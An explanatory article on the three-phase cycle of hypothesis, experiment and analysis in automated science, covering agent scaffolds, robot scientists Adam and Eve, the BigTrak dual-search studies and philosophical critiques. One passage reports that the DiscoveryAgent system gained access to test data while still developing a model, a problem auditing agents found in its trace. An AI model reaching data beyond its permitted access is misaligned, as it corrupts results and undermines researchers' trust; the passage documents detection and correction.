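# The three-phase cycle of scientific discovery in automated research: hypothesis, experiment and analysis

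## The three phases and the systems that carry them out

In automated research, software, sometimes with laboratory robots, does part of the work scientists would otherwise do. Most recent systems rely on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The builders of these systems often describe research as a cycle of three phases: find a hypothesis worth testing, design and run an experiment, then analyse the result and use it to revise the hypothesis before starting again.

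This three-phase division is a model of research that evidence can support or undermine. Its practical value depends on how well AI systems perform in each phase and where in the cycle people are still needed.

### What goes into each phase and what comes out

*Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) is a survey that sets out the scheme. A person starts the process by stating a broad goal or problem. Hypothesis discovery, the first phase, turns that goal into statements an experiment could test. It begins with knowledge extraction, which pulls facts out of papers, tables, diagrams and databases. Hypothesis generation then proposes candidates, and screening drops those that look implausible, infeasible, too costly or already known. This leaves a short list of falsifiable hypotheses.

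Experimental design and execution takes a hypothesis and returns data. The system writes a workflow, a plan detailed enough for a computer or an instrument to follow. If existing tools such as simulators, databases or robots are enough, the system writes code that calls them. Otherwise, it must first write a new tool, such as a new algorithm. Zhou and colleagues count both simulations and work with physical substances as experiments, and note that current systems mostly run simulations.

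In the result analysis and refinement phase, the system uses the data to produce a finding or identify a reason for another round. It may read plots and images directly, pass the data to specialist software, or write its own analysis code. When the result is unexpected, it can change the hypothesis, the experimental design or the computational tools. It does not always have to return to the start of the cycle. If a simulation has a bug, for example, the system can fix it and keep the same hypothesis.

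The feedback that drives a revision can come from the model's own review of its work, from outside tools and data, or from a human expert. Zhou and colleagues order these sources by how hard the result is to verify, with human judgement for the hardest cases. They also concede that self-correction alone is often insufficient, because language models are bad at judging their own output. Much therefore depends on having a verifier, which is anything outside the model's own opinion that checks a claim, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a measurement. Their category of external evaluation is broader, because it includes the debates inside AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes biomedical hypotheses, where the critics are also language models.

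The borders between the phases are also less sharp than they look in a diagram. The survey places the Scientific Generative Agent, which pairs a language model with simulators, under the screening of hypotheses. But that system screens hypotheses by running simulations, which count as experiments under the survey's own definition. BioDiscoveryAgent, which chooses genes to perturb and uses each round's results to choose the next batch, appears under both design and refinement. Anyone who wants to measure performance in the first phase must decide whether such work belongs to it.

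### What a scientific agent consists of

A scientific agent is a system that uses a language model to plan, call tools and act over many steps to do part of a research project. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out that a model on its own can only emit text, and that it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt.

The rest comes from the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold runs a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the task and any other information the model needs, and the model replies with the next action. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the outcome to the prompt and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit on time or steps is reached. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is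 the "harness", a common name for the same software. They split H into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the prompt, controlling the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking and governing the work. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that then executes it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, find that this distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the running program keeps rebuilding the prepared parts.

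A tool is code that the scaffold runs when the model calls it. It may read a file, query a chemical database, start a simulation or move a robotic arm. Without tools, an agent could write about an experiment but not perform one.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to the task and the scaffold adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on sources as well as its training. The documents are mostly papers in hypothesis discovery, but they may be descriptions of tools in experimental design. For example, TxAgent, an agent for choosing medical treatments, uses a retrieval model to select from 211 tools.

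Memory lets an agent build on earlier work that the model itself does not retain. The simplest form is a file of notes that the scaffold feeds back to the model. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two kinds of memory. Its empirical memory is a plain-language report of findings that the system updates and prunes after each round, and its procedural memory tracks the code written so far. A director agent takes one hypothesis at a time and sends queries to sub-agents for coding, data analysis and literature search, while a review agent periodically criticises the work. Between rounds, a scientist can select, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or the system can choose it without human input.

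DiscoveryAgent saves every action along with the code and data at that moment. Such a record of what an agent read, wrote, ran and observed is called a trace. In one project, Queen and colleagues used separate auditing agents to search the trace and found that the system had gained access to the test data while it was still developing a model, a problem that a finished paper might not have revealed. They located the round where this happened, restored an earlier state, tightened the restrictions on what the code could access, and reran the affected research.

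The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. Gertler and colleagues report that the older model GPT-4o solved 21.5 per cent of the hard tasks with a scaffold written for the test and 6.7 per cent with AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold. A scaffold tailored to a test has an obvious advantage, so the gap does not measure how much scaffolds matter in general. It does mean that a score for how well a model does research depends on both the model and its scaffold.

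Zhou and colleagues distinguish scientific agents from general-purpose ones by their specialised databases, instruments and methods of reasoning, but this distinction has become less clear. Queen and colleagues had several systems classify variable stars from records of their brightness. DiscoveryAgent, which is not tied to any one science, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each type of star) of 86.23 per cent. An ordinary coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal reached 84.05 per cent, slightly above a model built on features that experts had designed by hand. The research scaffold helped, but on this task, which had a clear score, the general agent did nearly as well without it.

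### King's four classes

Agents of this kind are one of several types of system. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes four overlapping classes. Ross King helped build Adam and Eve, two early laboratory robots that chose their own experiments, and his classes reflect a concern with how much of the cycle a machine links together.

A scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search, coding or interpreting images, under close human direction. It has no plan of its own, because a person decides each step. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) makes the same distinction between assistants and agents, and adds that current agents take on longer tasks but still work under human supervision.

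An agentic scientific system plans its work. It breaks a goal into parts, searches, writes and runs code, inspects the output and revises its plan. King's examples include The AI Scientist, a 2024 program by Chris Lu and colleagues that goes from a machine-learning idea through experiments in code to a written paper. Many agentic systems never interact with the physical world.

A self-driving laboratory has that contact. It selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have fixed in advance. It works as a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next without human input. A-Lab, which synthesises inorganic materials, is one example. But a self-driving laboratory can work without an explicit hypothesis. For example, it may find the temperature that gives the best yield without any account of why that temperature works.

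An AI Scientist, in King's sense, also proposes hypotheses to explain its observations. It derives the consequences of those hypotheses, selects experiments to distinguish between them, and revises them based on the results. King considers Adam the first AI Scientist, within a narrow area of yeast genetics, and thinks no system yet matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

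Moving from an agentic system to a self-driving laboratory adds physical experiments but may lose the ability to form hypotheses, so the classes are not a simple ranking. *Embodied Science* (2026) describes the field as split in this way, between systems that reason and systems that execute, with few that sustain the whole cycle. The lower boundary of King's top class is also unclear. The definition accepts experiments run on a computer, so The AI Scientist cannot be excluded merely because it works only in software. A better reason to exclude it is that it only partly revises its ideas, but that is a matter of degree. King is stricter elsewhere, writing that any break in the loop "returns the system to the status of a tool". By that standard, a system is a tool if a scientist must choose each new hypothesis, however much the system does between those choices. Zhou and colleagues instead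 propose five levels of autonomy, across which the lead shifts gradually.

### A slow-growing yeast strain

To see how the phases fit together, suppose a laboratory has a strain of baker's yeast that grows more slowly than its parent strain in the usual glucose medium. A biologist asks an agent to find out why.

The agent begins with hypothesis discovery. It retrieves papers on slow-growing yeast and proposes three rival explanations: nutrient shortage, failed respiration and faulty regulation.

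- Nutrient shortage: a mutation has damaged an enzyme that the yeast needs to make some essential nutrient, such as an amino acid. The cells still make a little of it, so they grow, but slowly.
- Failed respiration: the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that burn fuel with oxygen, no longer work, and the yeast has to live by fermentation.
- Faulty regulation: the cells can make their nutrients and can respire, but a protein that controls the pace of growth is defective.

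During screening the agent discards a suggestion that the strain is "generally stressed", since no result would count against it.

The agent next designs an experiment. It needs conditions in which the explanations predict different results, so it does not repeat the glucose test, where they all predict slow growth. If the strain is short of a nutrient, adding that nutrient should speed up its growth. If respiration has failed, the strain should not grow at all on glycerol, a food that yeast can use only by respiring. *Slow Growth and Increased Spontaneous Mutation Frequency in Respiratory Deficient afo1- Yeast* reports this pattern in a real strain. If regulation is faulty, the nutrient should make little difference and the strain should still grow on glycerol. The agent includes the parent strain in every condition, because the extra nutrient might help any yeast. It then turns the plan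 into a layout of small wells and a list of commands for a robot that dispenses liquids. An instrument measures how cloudy each well becomes as the cells multiply, and the phase ends with a set of growth curves.

In result analysis, the agent extracts a growth rate from each curve and compares the strains. Suppose the nutrient speeds up the slow strain, but not to its parent's rate, and the strain grows on glycerol. Failed respiration now looks unlikely. A nutrient shortage looks more likely than before, but it does not explain the incomplete recovery. The agent could revise the hypothesis and propose that the strain has a second defect. It could revise the design and supply more of the nutrient, in case the cells absorb it badly. Or it could check its own software, which may have mistaken a late start for slow growth.

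Each of these readings depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are the assumptions behind a test other than the hypothesis itself. The instrument must work, the code must be correct, and the yeast in the well must still be the strain that was put there. The last assumption can fail because yeast mutates. In the study just mentioned, the respiration-deficient yeast readily acquired further mutations that restored its growth.

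Adam ran tests much like these on real yeast. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how the robot grew strains that each lacked one gene, with and without added nutrients, alongside normal yeast. It then used the results to update a computer model of yeast metabolism. In one case it reached a wrong conclusion. Adam had predicted that a certain gene codes for the enzyme glutaminase, and the growth of the strain without that gene matched the prediction. But the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so its hypotheses did not include this alternative explanation. Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene has both functions.

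## How research came to be described as a repeating cycle

Adam ran its cycle in the 2000s, but the idea that inquiry moves from a guess to a test and back again is more than a century old. Philosophers who described parts of the cycle disagreed about whether finding a hypothesis follows any method. Their disagreement matters for automated research because a program needs a method to generate hypotheses.

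### Peirce, Reichenbach and Popper

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce started from three kinds of inference, which he illustrated with beans in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878). In deduction, if all the beans in a bag are white, a handful from the bag must be white. In induction, if a handful from the bag is white, perhaps the whole bag is. The third kind, which Peirce called hypothesis and later abduction, moves from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it. If some white beans are lying on a table near a bag of white beans, perhaps they came from that bag.

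In his 1908 essay *A Neglected Argument for the Reality of God*, Charles Sanders Peirce arranged abduction, deduction and induction as stages of one inquiry. Abduction suggests an explanation, deduction works out what else would be true if the explanation were correct, and induction tests the explanation by comparing those predictions with experience. Sparkes and colleagues, who built the robot scientist Adam, kept the older sense of induction as inferring rules from known facts. They class Adam's guesses about genes as abduction.

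Peirce's stages cover parts of all three phases of the modern scheme, but they leave out the practical work of carrying out an experiment. They also explain less about how hypotheses are discovered than they seem to. In lectures at Harvard in 1903, Peirce described abduction roughly as follows: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be unsurprising; so there is reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so the inquirer must have thought of it beforehand. On that reading, abduction gives a reason to take a hypothesis seriously, which counts as screening in the modern scheme. Peirce's practical advice on screening included testing a hypothesis early if the test required few resources, even if the hypothesis was unlikely.

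In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, or how a person arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, or how that person defends it to others. He left discovery to psychology. For example, August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but this doesn't weaken the chemical evidence for the ring. Reichenbach's account applies to result analysis, which requires judging how strongly the data support a hypothesis. It deliberately leaves out hypothesis discovery and offers little help in choosing an experiment.

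Despite its title, Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English) excludes the same thing. Unlike Reichenbach, Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory probable. He wanted scientists to make bold conjectures and then try to refute them. This gives some guidance on experimental design, since a test is only worth running if the hypothesis could fail it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote the process as an explicit cycle, P₁ → TT → EE → P₂, in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, then to the elimination of errors, and then to a new problem. Popper does not supply a way to find the next conjecture. If the yeast agent of the previous section saw its prediction fail, it could use his logic to infer that something was wrong, but not what to change.

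### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, thought Popper had given up too early. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) he argued that finding a pattern in data is a kind of search. No search method guarantees success, but some are more efficient than others, so it makes sense to ask which ones a discoverer should use. The next year Simon and Glenn Lea described learning a rule as a search through two linked spaces, one of possible rules and the other of examples to try them on.

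Dunbar and Klahr, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, extended this pair of spaces to science. Their model, which *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (1988) calls Scientific Discovery as Dual Search, is the closest precursor of the three-phase scheme. They developed it by watching people work out what one button on a toy did.

The toy was BigTrak, a six-wheeled tank with a keypad. A user enters a program of up to 16 instructions, such as forward 5 or fire 2, and the tank carries them out. Dunbar and Klahr taught each participant every key except one, marked RPT for "repeat", which also takes a number. The participant then had to write programs and watch the tank to discover what RPT did. RPT 3 repeats the last three instructions once, but most people guess that it repeats something three times.

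A guess of this kind specifies what the number does, what the tank repeats, and how many times. Dunbar and Klahr treat each of these as a slot in a frame, a template that a person fills in to get a definite hypothesis. In the "counter" frame the number sets how many repetitions there will be, while in the "selector" frame it determines which instructions the tank will repeat.

The model has three components. In the first, searching the hypothesis space, the searcher recalls a suitable frame from memory or works one out from experimental results, then fills its slots to produce a fully specified hypothesis. In the second, testing the hypothesis, the searcher decides which aspect to examine, designs an experiment around it, predicts the result, runs the experiment and compares the outcome with the prediction. In the third, evaluating evidence, the searcher weighs all the results so far. If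 they are good enough, the search ends. If they count against the hypothesis, the searcher returns to the hypothesis space, and if they are inconclusive, the searcher runs another test.

One student's session illustrates the components. He first supposed that RPT N would repeat the whole program N times. He entered forward 2, RPT 2 and expected the tank to go six feet, but it went four. He then guessed that RPT repeated only the last instruction, and the result of a two-instruction program ending in RPT 1 was consistent with this. With RPT 4 he expected a long turn, but the tank ran the entire program twice. He found this strange and ran the same program again. He then stated the correct rule and checked it by changing only the number.

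Dunbar and Klahr describe the top level of their model as "a simple repeating cycle", and it closely matches the three phases. *Improving Students' Scientific Thinking*, a later review of science teaching by Klahr, Zimmerman and Matlen, makes the match closer. It pairs hypothesis search with asking questions and building models, experiment search with planning and carrying out investigations, and evaluation with analysing data and constructing explanations.

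The one real difference is that hypothesis discovery finishes before any experiment starts in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, whereas in the dual-search model people also run experiments while they are still looking for a hypothesis. They do this either to fill an empty slot in a frame or because they have no frame that fits. In *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, Klahr (1994) calls collecting data without a clear theory an essential part of discovery.

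### Theorists, experimenters and children

In the first BigTrak study, 20 undergraduates with some programming experience each had 45 minutes to find the rule. Nineteen succeeded, taking about 20 minutes on average. Seventeen began with the counter frame and none with the selector frame, so nearly everyone had to abandon their initial way of thinking about the key.

The students found the rule by two routes. Dunbar and Klahr classed 13 of them as experimenters. After several failed guesses, these students stopped stating hypotheses and just varied the number and the program's length. Eventually they tried a program of at least three instructions with a number greater than one but smaller than the program's length. Of the common guesses, only the correct rule fits what the tank does in that case, and the students inferred the rule from the result. The other seven students were theorists. They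 noticed that the tank sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program, concluded that the amount repeated must vary, and searched their memories for a role for the number that would allow this. They could propose the right rule before seeing an experiment that displayed it. Theorists took an average of 11 minutes and 9 experiments, while experimenters took 24 minutes and 18 experiments, about 6 of which had no stated hypothesis.

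Dunbar and Klahr had inferred the theorists' route from what students said aloud, so they tested whether it was possible. They asked 10 more undergraduates to list every way the key might work before touching it. Five of them included the correct rule. All 10 then found it by experiment, and those who had not listed it needed the same revealing kind of program as the earlier experimenters. The students had been told that others had proposed many different rules, which pushed them to think widely. The result therefore shows that memory alone can supply the right frame, but gives little indication of how often it would do so unprompted. Memory may also be more useful for understanding a toy, whose designer has the same stock of ideas as its users, than a yeast cell.

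The third study gave the original task to 22 children aged 8 to 11, all with 45 hours of practice in a simple programming language. Two found the rule, but 14, including those two, were certain that they had. The children differed from the adults more in how they used their results than in the experiments they ran. As with the adults, 17 per cent of their programs fell in the revealing region, although they also ran twice as many of the least informative programs. The 20 who failed considered only rules within the counter frame. When RPT 2 produced one repetition, some proposed that the tank repeated things N − 1 times, or N/2 times. Each new rule fitted the latest result, but the children seldom checked it against earlier ones.

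The children may have failed at evaluating evidence, or they may have lacked the knowledge to think of a selector at all. Dunbar and Klahr leave both explanations open. The follow-up experiments that Klahr summarises give some weight to knowledge and expectation. They suggest that running good experiments does not help much if the investigator would not consider the right hypothesis. The researchers proposed a rule to participants, always a wrong one, and varied how plausible the true rule was. Overall, 83 per cent of the Carnegie Mellon students found the true rule, against 33 per cent of children of about nine. When the true rule was implausible, the figures were 56 per cent for adults and 13 per cent for children, and none of the youngest group succeeded.

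### Programs that did part of the work

By the time of these studies, programs had been doing parts of the cycle for two decades. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) sorted such programs by whether they searched for hypotheses, experiments or both. Most of those it listed handled only hypotheses. The paper then split the hypothesis and experiment spaces into two each.

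DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford University began in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. The program used rules from chemists to narrow down the possible structures, predicted the spectrum of each, and ranked them by how well the predictions matched the measured spectrum. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned new rules for how molecules break up from the spectra of molecules whose structure chemists already knew. King counts it among the first important machine-learning systems. Together the two programs automated much of hypothesis discovery and analysis in one area of chemistry, but people still ran the spectrometer.

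BACON, by Patrick Langley, Simon and two colleagues, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its basic heuristics are short. If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, compute their product. If the result is the same in every row, report a law. Suppose the table gives each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the length of its year, P. Both rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies again:

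(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

Under Kepler's third law, D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit, so D³ and P² are both about 141.

BACON directly counters the claim that discovery has no method, at least for this kind of discovery. But someone had already chosen the two relevant columns of data and cleaned the numbers, work that was a large part of Kepler's problem. Klahr likewise criticized machine discovery in general for taking for granted that the data were already available for analysis.

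In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. No paper connected the two findings. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help, and a small controlled trial by Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues in 1989 found that it improved tolerance of cold in one form of the condition. His method of linking A (fish oil) to C (Raynaud's) through a shared B (blood viscosity) became the model for literature-based discovery. It covers extracting knowledge and generating a hypothesis, but clinicians still had to test the hypothesis.

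KEKADA, by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, came nearer to a full cycle. It formed hypotheses, planned experiments and checked for surprising results, but it could not carry out the experiments. Kulkarni and Simon used it to model Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

### Adam and Eve

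King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, joined the parts of the cycle in one system. It proposed functions for yeast genes, chose growth experiments to test them and used the results to rebuild parts of a model of how yeast makes certain amino acids. Its choices of experiment were competitive with human choices and cost a hundredth as much as random ones. The researchers already knew the right answers, so this was a test of the method. Later accounts often merge this system with Adam, a separate machine that the team commissioned at the end of 2005. The *Supporting Online Material* to Adam's main paper calls the 2004 machine the "first, semiautomated, Robot Scientist". Adam later repeated the 2004 experiments and did slightly better.

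The team then looked for new discoveries among orphan enzymes, which yeast appears to have because the reactions they drive take place, but for which nobody has identified the gene. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes how Adam looked for the missing genes. Adam searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for reactions with no known gene, found genes for the same type of enzyme in other organisms, and looked for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. If the hypothesis was right, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast when Adam added nutrients close to the enzyme's reaction in the metabolic network. Adam grew 24 copies of each combination of strain and medium and used statistical classifiers to look for the difference.

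It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. At the usual threshold of P < 0.05, the evidence supported 12 hypotheses for which the team knew of no earlier evidence. With 20 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result, but 13 of the 20 had P values of 0.0005 or less, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole. The more serious weakness is that growth is indirect evidence, because removing a gene can change how yeast grows for reasons unrelated to the enzyme in question.

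The team therefore checked some of the results by hand. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without being sure which genes encoded it. The researchers purified the three proteins and found that all of them catalyzed the reaction outside the cell. A search of the literature then found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions only because its database was incomplete. Those six serve as a control, showing that the method can find true answers. One of the three lysine genes was among them, so the enzyme tests directly confirmed only two of the 12 new findings, and in the supporting material the researchers say only that one of those two "probably" encodes the enzyme. The paper reports no comparable test of the other ten.

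King, Rowland and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, based on Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine can only do what people know how to order it to do. Perhaps everything Adam found was already implicit in the way they had set up the problem. They accept that the knowledge was modest but reply that it was not trivial, since the lysine enzyme had puzzled biologists for 50 years. Both points seem right. Adam's hypotheses all paired a gene with an enzyme, and people had supplied that form. In Dunbar and Klahr's terms, Adam could fill the slots in a frame but not change the frame. Its likely mistake over glutaminase resembles the children's trouble with the counter, because the results for 11 nutrients all agreed with the wrong idea and the better explanation lay outside Adam's model.

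Eve, the successor, searched for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe three modes. In the first, Eve tests a library of compounds one after another. In the second, it retests the promising ones at several doses. In the third, it fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, uses the model to pick more compounds, and updates the model with the results. People engineered the yeast strains for the tests, defined the prediction problem and started some of the programs by hand.

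Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme called DHFR in *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite. In a separate test on the enzymes themselves, 0.16 micromoles per litre halved the activity of the parasite's version, while halving the activity of the human version took more than 165. Others had already shown that TNP-470 acts against a related malaria parasite through a different enzyme, so the new finding was the second target.

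This finding came from the first two modes, systematic screening and retesting. It is good evidence that the robot and its assays work, but it is not evidence that the learning cycle finds drugs. Williams and colleagues ran that cycle physically for three rounds of 96 compounds, but their claim that it saves money comes from simulations that replayed an earlier screen of 14,400 compounds. In one simulation, the cheapest option was to test between a third and a half of the library and accept missing some active compounds. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve and today's AI Scientists to Adam.

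### The two spaces return

Language models removed one of Adam's limits, because a hypothesis can now be any sentence. But Joshi, Shethia and Lam argue in *SHELDON*, published in October 2026, that existing agents still gather evidence about the hypotheses they already have and then propose variations on them, so they don't examine assumptions that all the hypotheses share. Their remedy comes from Klahr and Dunbar.

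SHELDON is a scaffold that keeps separate maps of possible hypotheses and possible observations. The observation space replaces the experiment space of 1988 because an agent may get evidence by searching a log or reading a file as well as by running a test. In each round, the system looks for new observations and ideas, investigates each hypothesis separately, looks for evidence that would distinguish between the hypotheses, and then refines some and sets others aside. It records whether each observation supports, refutes or has no bearing on each hypothesis, or still needs assessment. A new observation is provisional and cannot count as a refutation until the system encounters it again. This helps keep the system from discarding hypotheses because of a bug or a misreading.

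In one case, SHELDON had to find out why an online shop was failing. It found that payment errors began at 20:35 while investigating one hypothesis, and found the message "Invalid token" while investigating another. In the next round, it combined these findings into a new hypothesis about a payment fault, which was not a refinement of either earlier one. This is close to what the BigTrak experimenters did when they let results suggest a frame.

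Joshi and colleagues compared SHELDON with other agents that used the same main model, GPT-5.6-terra. They also removed the observation space to see how much it contributed.

| Task | SHELDON | Best other system | SHELDON without the observation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients from records (DiagnosisArena) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| Finding the cause of software faults (ORCA-Bench) | 66.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
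| Inferring rules for grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 59.2 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Designing a small quantum circuit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The observation space clearly helps. Without it, SHELDON loses its whole lead on the diagnosis task and half its lead on the software faults. The remaining half must come from something else in the scaffold, and removing the direct comparison of hypotheses also lowered the score on every task. The samples are not large, though. Joshi and colleagues analyse 30 software incidents, and if the scores come from the same 30, the observation space accounts for a difference of four incidents.

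The count of causes is more informative about the cycle itself. The 30 incidents had 77 true causes in total. SHELDON proposed 59 of them and investigated 58 of those. GoS, an agent that focuses on whichever hypothesis currently looks most probable, proposed 36 and investigated 23. SHELDON proposed 40 of its 59 causes through exploration and the other 19 by refining hypotheses after a test.

None of these tasks required a physical experiment. In the diagnosis task, doctors had already ordered the tests and the agent read the results, so much of the experiment phase was done beforehand. The wider search can also be expensive. On a problem that involved rearranging database tables so a language model could process them more cheaply, SHELDON's best score was 0.7245 and cost $14.42, while the coding agent Codex reached 0.7109 for $0.22.

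## Whether real research follows the cycle

In the BigTrak studies and the tests of SHELDON, the investigator had a fixed question and a limited set of things to try, but working scientists often have neither. Since the 1960s, several scientists, historians and sociologists have argued that the cycle is a tidy reconstruction made after the work is over. Their evidence concerns both how scientists write and what they do.

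### What papers hide

In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the standard paper is fraudulent because it misrepresents how scientists think, not because they invent data. It gives the results first and discusses their meaning last, as if the researcher had collected facts without expectations and then noticed a pattern. Medawar thought nobody works this way. In his view, researchers begin with an expectation, which determines what they treat as relevant and which experiments they run, so he wanted papers to open with the discussion. His example of research without an expectation was Mass Observation, a British project that recorded what people did and said in pubs and trains, and he thought nothing important came of it.

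Medawar's talk undermines the use of published papers as evidence of how research proceeds, but not the cycle itself. He preferred Popper's account of conjecture and test, which is close to the three phases.

In September 1820 the French physicist André-Marie Ampère began working on the newly discovered link between electricity and magnetism, and within three weeks he had the basic concepts of a new theory. Friedrich Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, reconstructs those weeks from papers Ampère wrote at the time and finds that he had no clear research programme until the end of them. Earlier historians had missed this, partly because the sources were hard to piece together and partly because of how Ampère later described his own work. Steinle argues that once scientists have the right concepts, it is difficult for them to describe what it was like to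 work without them. He does not accuse them of falsifying their reports.

### Experiments before hypotheses

Ampère was responding to Hans Christian Ørsted, a Danish physicist who had reported in July 1820 that a wire carrying an electric current turns a nearby compass needle. Others repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe what they had seen. Physicists usually described forces as attraction or repulsion, and neither seemed to fit. The needle tended to lie across the wire, and it turned the opposite way when the wire ran below it instead of above. A description could take half a page and apply to only one arrangement of battery, wire and needle.

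Without suitable concepts, nobody could state a precise hypothesis about the effect. Ampère, and a year later Michael Faraday in London, varied the arrangement and looked for rules and a vocabulary that would make them simple. Ampère imagined a swimmer who moves along the wire with the current and faces the needle. The needle's north pole always turns towards the swimmer's left.

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, called this practice exploratory experimentation. It is typical of periods when researchers lack a theory, or even a set of concepts, for what they are studying. The experimenter still works systematically, varying many conditions to find out which are essential and looking for the simplest case that shows the effect. Elliott (2007) examines nanotechnology as a recent example.

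Steinle seems to contradict Medawar, who said that even exploratory work starts with an expectation. Whether they disagree depends largely on what counts as an expectation. Ampère presumably expected the position of the wire to matter, or he would have had no reason to move it, but this expectation did not predict what he would see. Zhou and colleagues' first phase ends with hypotheses that an experiment could refute, so by their standard Ampère started in the second phase.

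Steinle chose this episode because the existing concepts had broken down, so it can't show how often research proceeds this way. But exploration also happens outside upheavals in physics, since many of the BigTrak students ran trials without a stated hypothesis.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a broader claim in *Representing and Intervening* (1983): experimentation has a life of its own, and theory does not always set its agenda. He was one of the writers whom Mayo (1994), in *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error*, calls the new experimentalists, who took up the subject after philosophers of science had long concentrated on theory. One of Hacking's cases is David Brewster, a Scottish physicist who studied how reflection polarises light. In the 1810s Brewster found that the reflected light is completely polarised when it strikes the surface at an angle θ,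 measured from the perpendicular, for which

tan θ = n

where n is the refractive index of the material. For glass with n = 1.5, θ is about 56 degrees. Brewster believed that light consists of particles, but his law later became part of the wave theory. According to Hacking, he was testing neither theory and simply wanted to know how light behaves. This is good evidence that useful experiments do not need a theory to test. It is weaker evidence against the cycle, because Brewster still had to propose the tangent rule and check it on different materials.

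An AI agent can also start with experiments. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) describes SciExplorer, which receives a general task and an unknown simulated physical system. The agent chooses a numerical experiment, analyses the result, forms hypotheses and chooses another experiment, until it judges that it has enough information. This is closer to how Faraday worked than to testing a list of hypotheses drawn up in advance. But SciExplorer can describe what it finds using the mathematics and physics its model has learned, while Faraday had to develop new concepts.

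### Inside the laboratory

In the 1970s Bruno Latour spent nearly two years observing a laboratory that studied brain hormones at the Salk Institute in California. *Laboratory Life* (1979), which he wrote with the sociologist Steve Woolgar, describes how a laboratory turns samples into charts and figures, and then into claims. A claim becomes a fact when other scientists use it without mentioning who made it or how.

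One of their stories is about a scientist they call Slovik, whose test worked in some places and failed in others. In the short version, Slovik guessed that selenium in the local water might explain the difference, checked, and was right. This version fits the cycle. In the longer version, a university required graduate students to take a course outside their field, and one student chose selenium. Slovik heard her mention at a seminar a suggested link between selenium in water and the geography of cancer.

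A defender of the cycle can accept both versions. Reichenbach had already set aside the question of where ideas come from, and checking the water was a sound test whatever prompted it. The longer version is more of a problem for someone who wants to automate hypothesis discovery, because an agent that searched only the literature on Slovik's test might never have come across selenium.

Running an experiment can also depend on knowledge that written articles don't convey. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment might cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest type before could make another in a few days. But everyone who worked only from written articles failed, as Collins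 recalled in *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021). The people who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser.

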